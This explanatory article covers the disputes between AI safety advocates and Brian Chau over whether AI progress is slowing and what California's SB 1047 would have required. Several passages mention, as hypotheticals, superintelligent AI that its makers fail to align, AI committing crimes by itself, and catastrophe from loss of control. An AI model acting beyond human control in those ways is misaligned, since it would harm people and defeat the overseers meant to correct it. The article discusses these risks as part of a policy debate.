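# AI Safety Advocates' Responses to Brian Chau and From the New World

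## Who Brian Chau is and what he argued

Brian Chau is a writer and former machine learning engineer who campaigned against AI safety regulation in the United States. He runs From the New World, a newsletter and podcast on Substack, and in 2024 he became the first executive director of Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit created to oppose what its founders called an "escalating panic" around AI. From 2023 he argued that AI progress was slowing, that rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would badly damage research and competition, and that a few rich donors sustained the demand for those rules. His main target was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. AI safety advocates, the writers and organizations who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want research or rules to prevent one, answered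 him by name on a few points but mostly answered other people who had made the same charges.

Chau studied pure mathematics and graduated from the University of Waterloo, according to the notes to Razib Khan's interview with him on Unsupervised Learning (2025). His biography at The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, also lists international awards in computer science. *From the New World* has always covered subjects besides AI. One podcast directory lists 110 episodes, with guests such as Mark Lutter of the Charter Cities Institute and Kevin Dolan, who organizes a conference on natalism, and new episodes were still coming out in May 2025. When Chau appeared on The Jim Rutt Show (2023), he and Rutt discussed AI mainly as a political and cultural force, including why it threatens the established press, how to encourage a plurality of viewpoints, and the "nanny rails" that companies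 fit to their chatbots.

AFTF was founded in early 2024. Chau discussed it with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism*, released on April 26, 2024. It is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organization that American law allows to lobby. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chairs the board. Its members include Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who heads the AI hardware startup Extropic. Verdon is also a founder of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement whose followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. As executive director, Chau wrote against SB 1047 in Reason, a libertarian magazine, and signed the *Open Letter* that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which Newsom did on September 29, 2024.

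Chau was still executive director of Alliance for the Future when Khan's interview appeared on January 29, 2025, but he has since left. The group's *About Us* page now lists him under "Alumni" as former executive director and current author of a newsletter called AI Pluralism. The page gives no date for the change. The newsletter already had that name before the nonprofit existed, when Rutt pointed listeners to it in September 2023.

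### The people he was arguing with

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Many give to global health or animal welfare. Others concluded that advanced AI might be among the largest dangers humanity faces, and moved their money and careers to address it. Laura J. Nelson of the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, described EA as a broad philosophy that had become divisive in Silicon Valley, partly because of its attention to worst cases in AI. She also noted that opponents call the nonprofits close to EA "doomers". Verdon and other accelerationists were using that word freely by November 2023. The Independent reported that they saw the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month as a doomer coup.

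Chau often mentions two organizations, Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder of AI safety work. It is the grantmaker through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chau names CAIS as a co-sponsor of SB 1047.

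Much of the quarrel is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable intellectual work at about human level. In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, an essay from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Chau quoted Open Philanthropy's stricter definition, which is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to perform nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly what a human would cost or less. He also quoted Altman's looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The cost condition matters because a good part of Chau's case is about expense.

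The advocates' fears go beyond AGI in this sense. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show on the subject, described the fear in three steps in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, recorded in June 2026. He argued that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is coming soon, and that its makers will fail to align the first such systems, that is, to give them goals compatible with human survival. Even if they succeeded, he argued, competition in a world full of such systems would still end badly for people. Many advocates hold milder views. The supporters of SB 1047 worried about nearer dangers, such as an AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or lets hackers take down the power grid, and one can worry about those without believing that extinction is likely.

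### The argument

Chau's argument begins with engineering. He thought that both optimists and pessimists in Silicon Valley tended to assume indefinite growth, and that hardly anyone had asked where the recent gains came from. He argued that most came from parallelization, or carrying out many calculations at once, and from chips and low-level software designed for it. Gains like these tend to come only once. He compared the older way of running machine learning on general-purpose hardware to a nuclear plant that uses all its output to power a giant flashlight shining on solar panels. Removing the flashlight and wiring the plant straight to the grid is an enormous improvement, but it can only be done once. After that, progress depends on buying more hardware and electricity, and costs rise quickly. Chau expected the various sources of progress to follow an S-curve, steep in the middle and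 flat at the top, and he put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5 percent. He was still arguing for diminishing returns when he spoke to Khan in 2025.

If Chau is right, the extinction scenario loses its main support, since it needs a machine far beyond present ones and needs it soon. Chau argued that the severity of the concerns rested on incorrect assumptions, and that effective altruists in particular should lower their estimates. His forecast also supports his case against regulation. He thinks progress is "neither inevitable nor infinite", so a clumsy law might end it, whereas someone who believes AI progress is unstoppable can assume that a little regulation will do little harm because the technology will arrive anyway. The manifesto that Alliance for the Future published on his Substack makes the same point. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who warned against the notion that technology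 has a momentum of its own, and gives the example of nuclear energy, where a crackdown proved much harder to reverse than it would have been to prevent.

Chau wrote that wide adoption of the models that already existed, with no further improvement, would amount to an economic revolution. AFTF promised faster scientific discovery, quicker approval of infrastructure and an end to much of the paperwork that fills office jobs. It also claimed that restrictions on "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and military applications, would lead to American deaths, because the country's armed forces have long drawn on a free civilian industry. Chau weighs these large benefits, which he thinks politicians could easily throw away, against a catastrophe he considers unlikely.

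For harms that people can already do with AI, such as fraud or identity theft, the manifesto proposes banning the harmful act and leaving the tool alone. This principle doesn't depend on any forecast. The state punishes a criminal who writes a hacking program in C++, not the inventors of C++, and nobody prosecutes the designers of the email protocol when a swindler uses email. AFTF thought the principle applied especially to AI because AI is "a process, not an object", a set of statistical methods that nearly every company will use, so an agency to license it would be like an agency to license statistics.

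According to the manifesto, rules of the kind Chau opposes benefit established firms, which have tried throughout history to regulate newer competitors out of existence and can use licensing schemes to do so. Open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, is the natural counterweight. Training a large model costs a great deal (tens of millions of dollars in hardware for Meta's Llama 2, according to the manifesto), but once somebody has paid, others can adapt the model cheaply and look for its flaws. Chau's interest in pluralism adds a political argument. If a few West Coast companies own the systems through which people get their information, those companies' views will influence all of it. AFTF quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that AI has to be diverse for the same reason the press does.

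In the summer of 2024, Chau applied these arguments to a California bill in *Block SB 1047*, published in From the New World. He predicted that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups", because startups are less able to bear the work of compliance. He thought a threshold based on model size would protect small companies only for a while, since computing gets cheaper and models grow. He also argued that developers who released their models openly would be responsible for what other people did with them. He preferred the roadmap from a bipartisan US Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, which he read as putting funding for AI research ahead of restrictions on it.

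Chau argued that the bill got so far because its backers had both money and conviction. AFTF had already written of a "well-funded opposition" with billions of dollars and connections in Washington, London and Brussels. In *Block SB 1047*, he called CAIS an "extremist organization" and described the whole school of thought as the project of big tech donors, chiefly Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. He warned that California risked capture by an ideology that both national parties rejected. AFTF, by contrast, claimed to speak for ordinary users, builders and founders.

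Chau's later claims do not depend entirely on the first. A person could expect AGI within five years and still think SB 1047 a bad bill, and who backs a law does not settle whether it is good. But each claim makes the next more plausible. If the danger is remote and the rules are harmful, it is puzzling that intelligent people want the rules, and the donors offer an explanation. Chau's tone also changed. In the essay on diminishing returns, he addressed effective altruists as people he might persuade and cautioned that his data were far from complete. A year later he was writing about "unelected decels", a jeering short form of "decelerationists".

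### Who answered him, and where

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, which ran in the magazine *Asterisk* in May 2024, is the only published article that responds to Chau by name at any length. Mowshowitz, who covers AI news in detail on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, favored SB 1047 with amendments. The article mainly goes through common objections to the bill, and it discusses Chau twice, on the powers of the state office the bill would have created and on whether the bill aimed at companies able to compete with OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote it before the California senate passed the bill, so he was answering an earlier AFTF impact analysis, a call to action and a remark of Chau's rather than the fuller case in *Block SB 1047*.

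The article is a shortened version of *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a much longer post that Mowshowitz published on May 2, 2024, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write. A little later, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large readership among effective altruists, addressed many of the same charges in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He did not mention Chau and referred readers to Mowshowitz for details. He later gave the supporters' account of how the bill came about in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also published a general response to inaccurate descriptions of the bill, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

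The exchange about the slowdown was quieter. Chau posted his essay *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a reader left a long, courteous comment doubting several of the obstacles he had described. He got the most time on podcasts, though the hosts were more interviewers than opponents. Labenz is a partial exception. Months after their conversation, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he would sign the bill if he were governor, although he had wavered when one draft seemed to give a proposed oversight board too much power.

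Much of the rest took place on X, formerly Twitter, where Chau argued constantly. Two of his threads head the reading list at the end of *Block SB 1047*. Many of those exchanges can no longer be read in full, because only a line quoted in an article survives, or a reply remains without the post it answered. The record is fullest on SB 1047, where Mowshowitz quoted Chau's words and answered them. It is much thinner on the donors, where advocates were mostly responding to journalists and other critics who had made the same accusation.

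## Is AI progress slowing, and does that remove the danger?

Chau planned *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023) as a three-part series on hardware, algorithms and data. The first part covers only hardware but includes his forecast for AI as a whole. He cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Brian, and a reader there wrote the most useful reply.

### Why Chau expected a slowdown

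ChatGPT and similar systems spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. The entries in the result do not depend on one another, so a chip can work on thousands of them in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed to draw images, do far more of this parallel work than ordinary processors, and Google built its own chips specifically for machine learning. Chau dated the big change to the early and middle 2010s, after the chipmaker Nvidia had given programmers close control over its GPUs and then a software library for machine learning. He disliked people crediting Moore's law, the long-running rise in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, because he thought most of the gains came from organizing chips around parallel work.

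Low-level software brought a similar gain. Software translates programs written in languages such as Python into instructions for a chip, but it follows fixed rules and often produces many times more instructions than a skilled person would write. Engineers therefore wrote short routines by hand, called kernels, for the operations that machine learning repeats most. Chau argued that this brings a huge gain only once, because after a junior engineer has replaced the automatic version, a better engineer can improve on it only slightly. He also described a "kernel curse", in which researchers favor operations that already have fast kernels because a new kind of model runs slowly until someone writes kernels for it. The field then drifts toward small variations on existing designs.

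Once the one-time gains are gone, progress depends more on buying chips. Chau cited an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that training a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) would cost about $300 million and take 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about three months. Training one with ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and take a million chips more than two years. The cost rises a hundredfold because the larger model needs ten times the computation for each piece of text, and developers also train it on about ten times as much text. Chau acknowledged that better designs could raise this limit, but he thought developers were about to face a trade-off they had so far avoided.

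Chau concluded that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down" and that its methods had stagnated or would probably do so within ten years, so he put the odds of AGI by 2043 at under 5 percent. He also said economic forecasters should assume that AI would stay fairly close to what it could do in 2023. The hardware argument supports only part of this, because better algorithms and data can raise performance on the same chips. Chau left his case about those to the later parts.

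That spring, Open Philanthropy (2023) held a contest that also used the year 2043 and the definition of AGI that Chau quoted. It offered $225,000 for essays that might change its thinking about AI. The judges, all employees, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. Chau's estimate was lower than any of theirs, though others went lower still. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) pointed out how demanding the contest's definition was. It excluded an AI that outperformed people but cost too much to run, as well as a cheap one with uneven abilities. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, the organizer said the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, who had wanted the best challenges to their own view.

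### The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum

The reader began with chips, the first of Chau's sources of progress. Chau had relied on a paper that compared Nvidia products over time. Consumer chips improved most with the newest ones, from 2019, while industrial chips improved most with those from 2016 and 2017. Chau thought that consumer products were simply catching up with industry. The reader objected that this pattern rested on four data points, with one trend slowing and the other accelerating, and gave little support to either side. Data from the research group Epoch AI showed computing power per dollar doubling every two or three years for nearly two decades, a total increase of between about 60-fold and 500-fold. The reader saw no reason for that to stop. Chau had also remarked that newer chips were somewhat less efficient per dollar, but he took this from a comparison published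 in January 2023, and prices at one moment cannot establish what happens over twenty years.

The reader found no argument for Chau's claim that kernel-writing had "exhausted its low-hanging fruit". This is a little harsh, because his comparison of the junior engineer with the automatic translator is an argument, though he gave no measurements to support it. The reader agreed that the kernel curse was real but was more hopeful about it. The reader thought that if AI coding assistants learned to write kernels, a new kind of model would no longer start at a disadvantage, and researchers could test ideas that had been too slow to try.

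Algorithms had also become easier to parallelize before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can process a whole passage at once during training, while older recurrent networks went through it step by step. The reader saw no particular reason why this could not happen again. Neil Thompson had shown that many fundamental algorithms were already close to the best possible, but the reader doubted that this applied to machine learning, where measured performance matters more than mathematical guarantees.

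Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. The reader cited estimates that they halve it every 16 months or every 9 months, depending on how the change is measured. Over five years, the computing needed falls about 13-fold at the slower rate and about 100-fold at the faster one. At the faster rate, Chau's $30 billion training run would cost $300 million five years later, even if chips got no cheaper. But these estimates cover performance levels that AI has already reached, and the reader was unsure whether they applied to new ones.

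Later work gives more reason for caution about those rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blogger who disclaims expertise disputes the claim that training efficiency improves exponentially. The blogger estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer, have produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. Halving the compute required every 16 months would have produced about a 60-fold gain by now. But the same post describes nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost, and cheaper chips explain only part of that drop.

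The reader conceded that a slowdown was "entirely possible, perhaps even likely", and that Chau's arguments were worth exploring against forecasts that assume decades of steadily cheaper computing. But the reader thought they had perhaps less force against forecasts of AGI within five or ten years. The reader allowed that maybe nobody would ever spend more than $10 billion on one training run, but thought high profits could bring in far more. The reader had once predicted a slowdown too, and had been less accurate than people who expected fast progress, such as Sam Altman and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The reader chose to concentrate on the fast scenarios because they were the most dangerous and the most neglected, a choice that requires only that Chau might be wrong.

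### Chau's later statements

A year later, the notes to Upstream's episode with Nathan Labenz still listed the essay as Chau's article on AI research. The April 2024 episode was about Chau's efforts to bring "informed AI optimism" to Washington. Labenz is also optimistic about much of the technology, and he worries more about the kind of system being built than about the pace of progress. He welcomes self-driving cars, which have one purpose and will not unexpectedly turn out to be capable of science. He is more concerned about a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal someone gives it.

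By the time Chau spoke to Khan in January 2025, many people were talking about a slowdown. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's methods, had told TIME that "it seems like we are stuck". According to the notes from Unsupervised Learning, Chau argued that scaling had started to hit diminishing returns, and he questioned whether more resources alone would keep making AI more powerful. This is narrower than his 2023 claim, because developers could run out of gains from larger models and still find gains elsewhere.

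### What has happened to the pace

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The o1-mini model scored about 137, so the trend would put the leader at about 165 two years later. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

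Epoch AI also checked four measures of AI progress for a change of pace and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI also had only about a year of older results for comparison, too little to detect a modest change.

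Chau could answer that an S-curve looks like this before it flattens. Scott Alexander took up that argument, without mentioning Chau, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agreed that no process grows forever, but thought people often announce the end of a trend far too soon. The airspeed record, for example, kept rising because a new type of engine took over whenever an old one reached its limit. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted that a well-known graph of AI capabilities would level off, but the next model released did not fit their curve.

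For people who do not understand what drives a trend, Alexander suggested assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. His version of the rule gives a trend that is *a* years old a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Counting from 2019, this gives a 22 percent chance that rapid AI progress ends within two years. In 2023, when the trend was four years old, the formula would have given about a 70 percent chance of an end within ten years, which is quite consistent with Chau's S-curve. It would have given only a one-in-three chance of an end within two years, which is less consistent with his belief that the slowdown had arrived or nearly so. Alexander would accept a departure from this default if a forecaster had a worked-out model with figures for data centers and algorithms, but Chau described a mechanism without making such a projection.

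The reader's hopes for coding assistants are harder to judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. Mowshowitz expected rapid change but said he would bet against that date, and later judged that he had been right. Researchers are trying the use the reader had in mind. In *Import AI 482*, Clark described AscendGYM, a benchmark Chinese researchers built to help AI write faster kernels for Huawei's chips. More code does not speed up research proportionally, because people still direct and review the work and experiments still need chips. But anyone who followed Chau's advice to plan for AI roughly as it was in 2023 would have planned badly.

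Some AGI forecasts differ greatly from Chau's. One mentioned on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25 percent chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs. A commenter there offered to bet against it, reasoning that for it to come true, employment in such work would have to be collapsing by the end of that year. Chau's forecast can't be settled until 2043, 17 years from now. Because it sets a strict condition on cost, he could be right about AGI in 2043 but wrong about most of the progress before then.

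### Ord's argument about cost

Part of the dispute is over what "diminishing returns" means. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* proposes using the phrase for results worse than the known scaling laws predict. Under those laws, each further improvement already requires multiplying the computing used, so Chau's example of a tenfold larger model at a hundredfold cost does not by itself show diminishing returns in this sense. Progress can continue at a steady pace as long as someone keeps paying for the additional computing.

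The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, made a better case in October 2025 that the computing will become too expensive. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord compared adding more of this training with letting a model think longer. Letting OpenAI's o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to about 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more training. Ord estimated that matching one of the jumps between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

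The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. A tenfold increase might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of training the underlying model. By mid-2025, however, xAI appeared to be spending as much on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on all the training before it. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord thought progress would then depend mostly on letting models think for longer, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

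Ord's argument is close to Chau's idea of an easy gain that nobody can repeat, but has much better numbers behind it. The Epoch index has not shown the slowdown, and was still close to its trend in September 2026, almost a year after Ord wrote. But the index does not measure what each point costs, so Ord could be right about the economics while companies stay on trend by finding more money or other methods.

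### Would a slowdown make AI safe?

A long enough delay would considerably weaken the advocates' case. Alexander has said, in a line quoted at Astral Codex Ten, that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". A slower pace would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to write rules.

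Chau's forecast still leaves some danger. Judges in Open Philanthropy's contest estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070, and their answers ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent. If the same odds applied to AGI by 2043, Chau's 5 percent chance of AGI by then would imply a risk of up to 2.5 percent by that date. He would surely reject the judges' odds, but he needs an argument about control, and the essay on hardware doesn't supply one. Some AI safety researchers share his doubt that language models will lead to AGI, but they expect a different kind of AI to do so eventually and think it might be harder to control.

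Some dangers could arise before AGI. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, saw early signs of diminishing returns from larger models but warned that even a small improvement might unlock a risky capability. Supporters of SB 1047 had such capabilities in mind when they warned about weapons and cyberattacks, which do not require an AI that can do every job.

A slowdown matters more to Shapira's scenario, which depends on someone soon building an AI far more capable than any human. Good evidence that progress was stopping would be a strong reason to doubt that scenario. The evidence so far points to continued progress, but a rising index score does not show that anyone will build such a system or that people would be unable to control it.

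## Claims and rebuttals about what SB 1047 would do

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The legislature amended it ten times before sending it to the governor in September, so a description that was accurate in April could be wrong by August. The dispute began in late April, when the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was current.

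Objections spread after someone claimed that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. Mowshowitz thought this claim was probably untrue but did not say who made it. It does not appear in either of the two posts about the bill in Chau's newsletter. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows no special hurry. A Senate committee sent the bill to another committee on April 23. On May 6 the Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, where costly bills wait for a later decision. The full Senate passed it on May 21.

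### How the bill worked in the spring of 2024

The April text applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or with enough computing that they should perform about as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. Mowshowitz estimated that such a training run would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought no model yet released, including GPT-4, had reached the threshold.

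The bill addressed "hazardous capabilities", meaning a model's ability to enable certain disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The list included weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, crimes that an AI commits by itself and that do as much damage, and other threats of comparable severity.

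A developer could avoid most of the duties through a "limited duty exemption". To claim one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The developer made this judgment itself and sent the state a certificate explaining it, without having to wait for approval.

SB 1047 would have required developers without an exemption to protect the model from theft before training began, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, follow official guidance, and write a safety plan with specific tests. It would also have required them to put reasonable safeguards against critical harms in place before release, have a senior officer certify compliance every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

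The certificates and reports would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division (FMD) in the state's Department of Technology. The Attorney General would have enforced the law by suing, and a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

### A new agency with police powers

AFTF circulated a call to action against the bill. As quoted by Mowshowitz in *Asterisk*, AFTF claimed the division would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Mowshowitz also attributed to Chau an impact analysis with the claim that the bill "concentrates power (even military power)" in the division. He may have credited the wrong person, because those words appear in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which quotes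 Chau as only one of many critics. Chau later recommended the analysis to his readers.

Mowshowitz called all this false, "to put it mildly". The division could not arrest anyone, enforce the rules or block a release. The April text supports him. The closest thing the division had to military power was a role in emergencies. It had to describe the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency and appoint a committee to advise the governor, who would decide whether to declare one.

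He also answered "No" to the milder charge that the bill created a new regulatory agency, because the division would sit inside an existing department. He was right about where it would sit, but this was not a good answer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described "a state entity to oversee the development of these models", and *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, called it a new government agency. The division could charge developers fees to cover its costs. It could also write rules with legal force, because developers without an exemption had to implement its guidance, and the Attorney General could sue those who didn't. Chau was right that California would have a new AI regulator, though with none of the powers that made AFTF's description frightening.

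### Jail for AI research

The threat of jail came from SB 1047's requirement that developers sign certificates under penalty of perjury. Chau wrote on X that the bill would make a paperwork mistake a felony. Mowshowitz replied that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not qualify. Scott Alexander added on Astral Codex Ten that doctors sign medical leave forms under the same penalty and do not go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong.

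The bill also treated a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. In his longer Q&A, Mowshowitz called good faith a complete defense, even after a catastrophe, but the April text did not go that far. The rule covered only exemptions claimed before training, and the 30 days could run out before anyone outside the company had used the model. A developer that discovered a mistake a year after release would have had to show that its original judgment was reasonable, and it risked a lawsuit, though not a perjury charge.

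Mowshowitz also argued that prosecutors hardly ever bring perjury cases. His figures included nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District. But the Northern District is a federal court district, and California would have prosecuted perjury under SB 1047 in its own courts, so the figures are little evidence of how large the risk was. The requirement of a knowing lie is a much better reason to think the risk was small.

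Chau's best evidence was a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate, which he quoted in his summer post urging Californians to block the bill. The committee expected the expansion of perjury law to cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. The criminal penalty was therefore real, and the legislature's own staff took it seriously enough to estimate its cost. But the estimate covered incarceration for lying to the state, so it does not support Chau's claim in the same post that people would go to jail for research or for failing to foresee how others used a model.

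Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had made a similar charge in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He was responding to an earlier critique by Mowshowitz and discussing an earlier version of the bill, which called the exemption a "positive safety determination". Ball wrote that developers who made such a determination and turned out to be wrong risked four years in jail. He then wondered how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, much the same point Mowshowitz later made against Chau.

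Ball objected more broadly to how Mowshowitz read laws. Mowshowitz had argued that critics imagined officials enforcing every word with no common sense. Ball answered that officials often do enforce the letter of the law, as anyone who had tried to build an American nuclear plant knew. He asked whose discretion would apply when officials did use it, and warned that a young company could go bankrupt while the courts worked out what a clause meant. This is a fair criticism of some of the replies, because Mowshowitz told critics to read the exact words when they were mild but expected regulators and courts to be sensible where the wording was careless.

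### OpenAI's competitors and startups

Chau wrongly said that the bill's supporters "literally specify that they want to regulate models capable of competing with OpenAI". The bill named no company, and OpenAI's own future models would have been among the first it covered.

He was presumably thinking of the performance test, which would have covered a startup that matched a 10^26-operation model with much less computing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that this stopped small companies from escaping the compliance costs of large ones. Mowshowitz replied that the computing threshold was only a rough way to identify dangerous abilities, and that a cheaper model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable purpose, but a startup with an efficient model would have had the same paperwork as OpenAI and less money to pay for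 it.

Mowshowitz thought compliance costs would be trivial compared with computing costs, and Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither had measured the cost, but they pointed out that the leading companies already ran similar tests. Ball was thinking about companies that hoped to join them. He objected when Mowshowitz mentioned the French company Mistral alongside Meta as a developer the bill might reach, because Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

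The bill would have imposed no direct duties on most startups, which build products on other companies' models. Chau answered in his summer post that these startups would have fewer models to build on if developers became reluctant to release them. That argument depends on how the bill would have affected open-source AI.

### Open source and the malware email

The bill imposed duties on a model's original developer but not on people who adapted the model. Alexander wrote that outsiders could do whatever they wanted with a released model. This slightly overstated their freedom, because the original developer had to set "reasonable requirements" for them. The shutdown rule applied only to copies in the developer's possession, so it did not make open release impossible.

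SB 1047 defined a derivative model to include any modified copy of a model, however much training someone had added, and any combination of a model with other software. Mowshowitz called this definition too broad because a company could spend heavily to make a weak open model far more capable and leave the original developer responsible. Chau had made the same point on X, and Mowshowitz credited him.

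In his summer post, Chau gave the example of an AI that writes a harmless introductory email, to which someone adds a link to malware and then uses it in a crime. Chau argued that the email and the malware together are a derivative model, so the developer could be liable. The AI researcher Quintin Pope had raised nearly the same case in the spring and estimated the damage. Cybercrime cost about $12.5 billion in 2023, according to the FBI. If criminals responsible for 5 percent of that used the best open model, the model would be involved in $625 million of damage, more than the bill's $500 million limit.

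Under the April text, a small program for writing emails would not have been covered, so the example only works with a frontier model that writes emails among other things. Combining that model with malware could produce a derivative model. But the $500 million in damage had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones, and most of the damage in Pope's total came from ordinary crime. Anyone can write an introductory email, so this skill alone would not be a hazardous capability. If the model had no hazardous capabilities, its developer could claim an exemption and would not have to provide safeguards at release.

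Chau's argument is stronger for a developer without an exemption, which needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using its model "to create a derivative model that was used to cause a critical harm". This clause did not repeat the condition that the harm be much more difficult to cause without a covered model. If hackers used the email to bring down a power grid, the Attorney General could have argued that the clause applied, and the developer would have had to show that its safeguards were reasonable. So Chau had found a weakness in the drafting, but he was wrong that the bill made developers liable "simply" because someone had combined their model with malware.

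Alexander conceded that the law was unclear about a phishing email that leads to a power plant exploding. Mowshowitz wanted to compare what criminals could do with a given model to what they could do with other models already known to be safe. Under that comparison, it would not matter which of these models a criminal used to write the email.

The two sides would have disagreed about the future of open models even if the bill had been perfectly drafted. Ball had written that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", and Mowshowitz replied that it would ban none of the existing ones. Ball clarified in his rebuttal that he meant new foundation models, the large general-purpose ones that others build on, and that he was worried about the years to come. Mowshowitz partly agreed. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so he accepted in the longer Q&A that the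 bill might in practice limit how capable open models could become, at some unknown level above GPT-4. Alexander thought it sounded good to keep a model that could help build nuclear weapons off the internet. Chau considered such dangers remote, so for him the limit would have drawbacks and almost no benefit.

### What changed over the summer

Chau's summer post was more careful than the call to action. He dropped the claims about police powers and "thoughtcrime", and replaced the claim that the bill literally singled out OpenAI's competitors with the defensible point that efficient startups would fall under the performance test. He kept the claims about a new agency, fees, the burden on startups and the threat to open source. He now tied the threat of jail to perjury, although he still wrote of incarcerating developers for bad predictions. He also claimed that the division could "direct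 criminal liability". The closest provision in the April text let the division propose jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill, and a council of judges could adopt or ignore them.

The post described the bill roughly as it left the Senate. On June 5 the California Legislature removed the performance test and added a cost test, so a covered model needed both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A cheap model that matched OpenAI's would no longer be covered. Under the new text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original computing, a figure Mowshowitz had suggested, did not count as a derivative. The comparison for hazardous capabilities now left out models that qualified for an exemption, much as he had asked.

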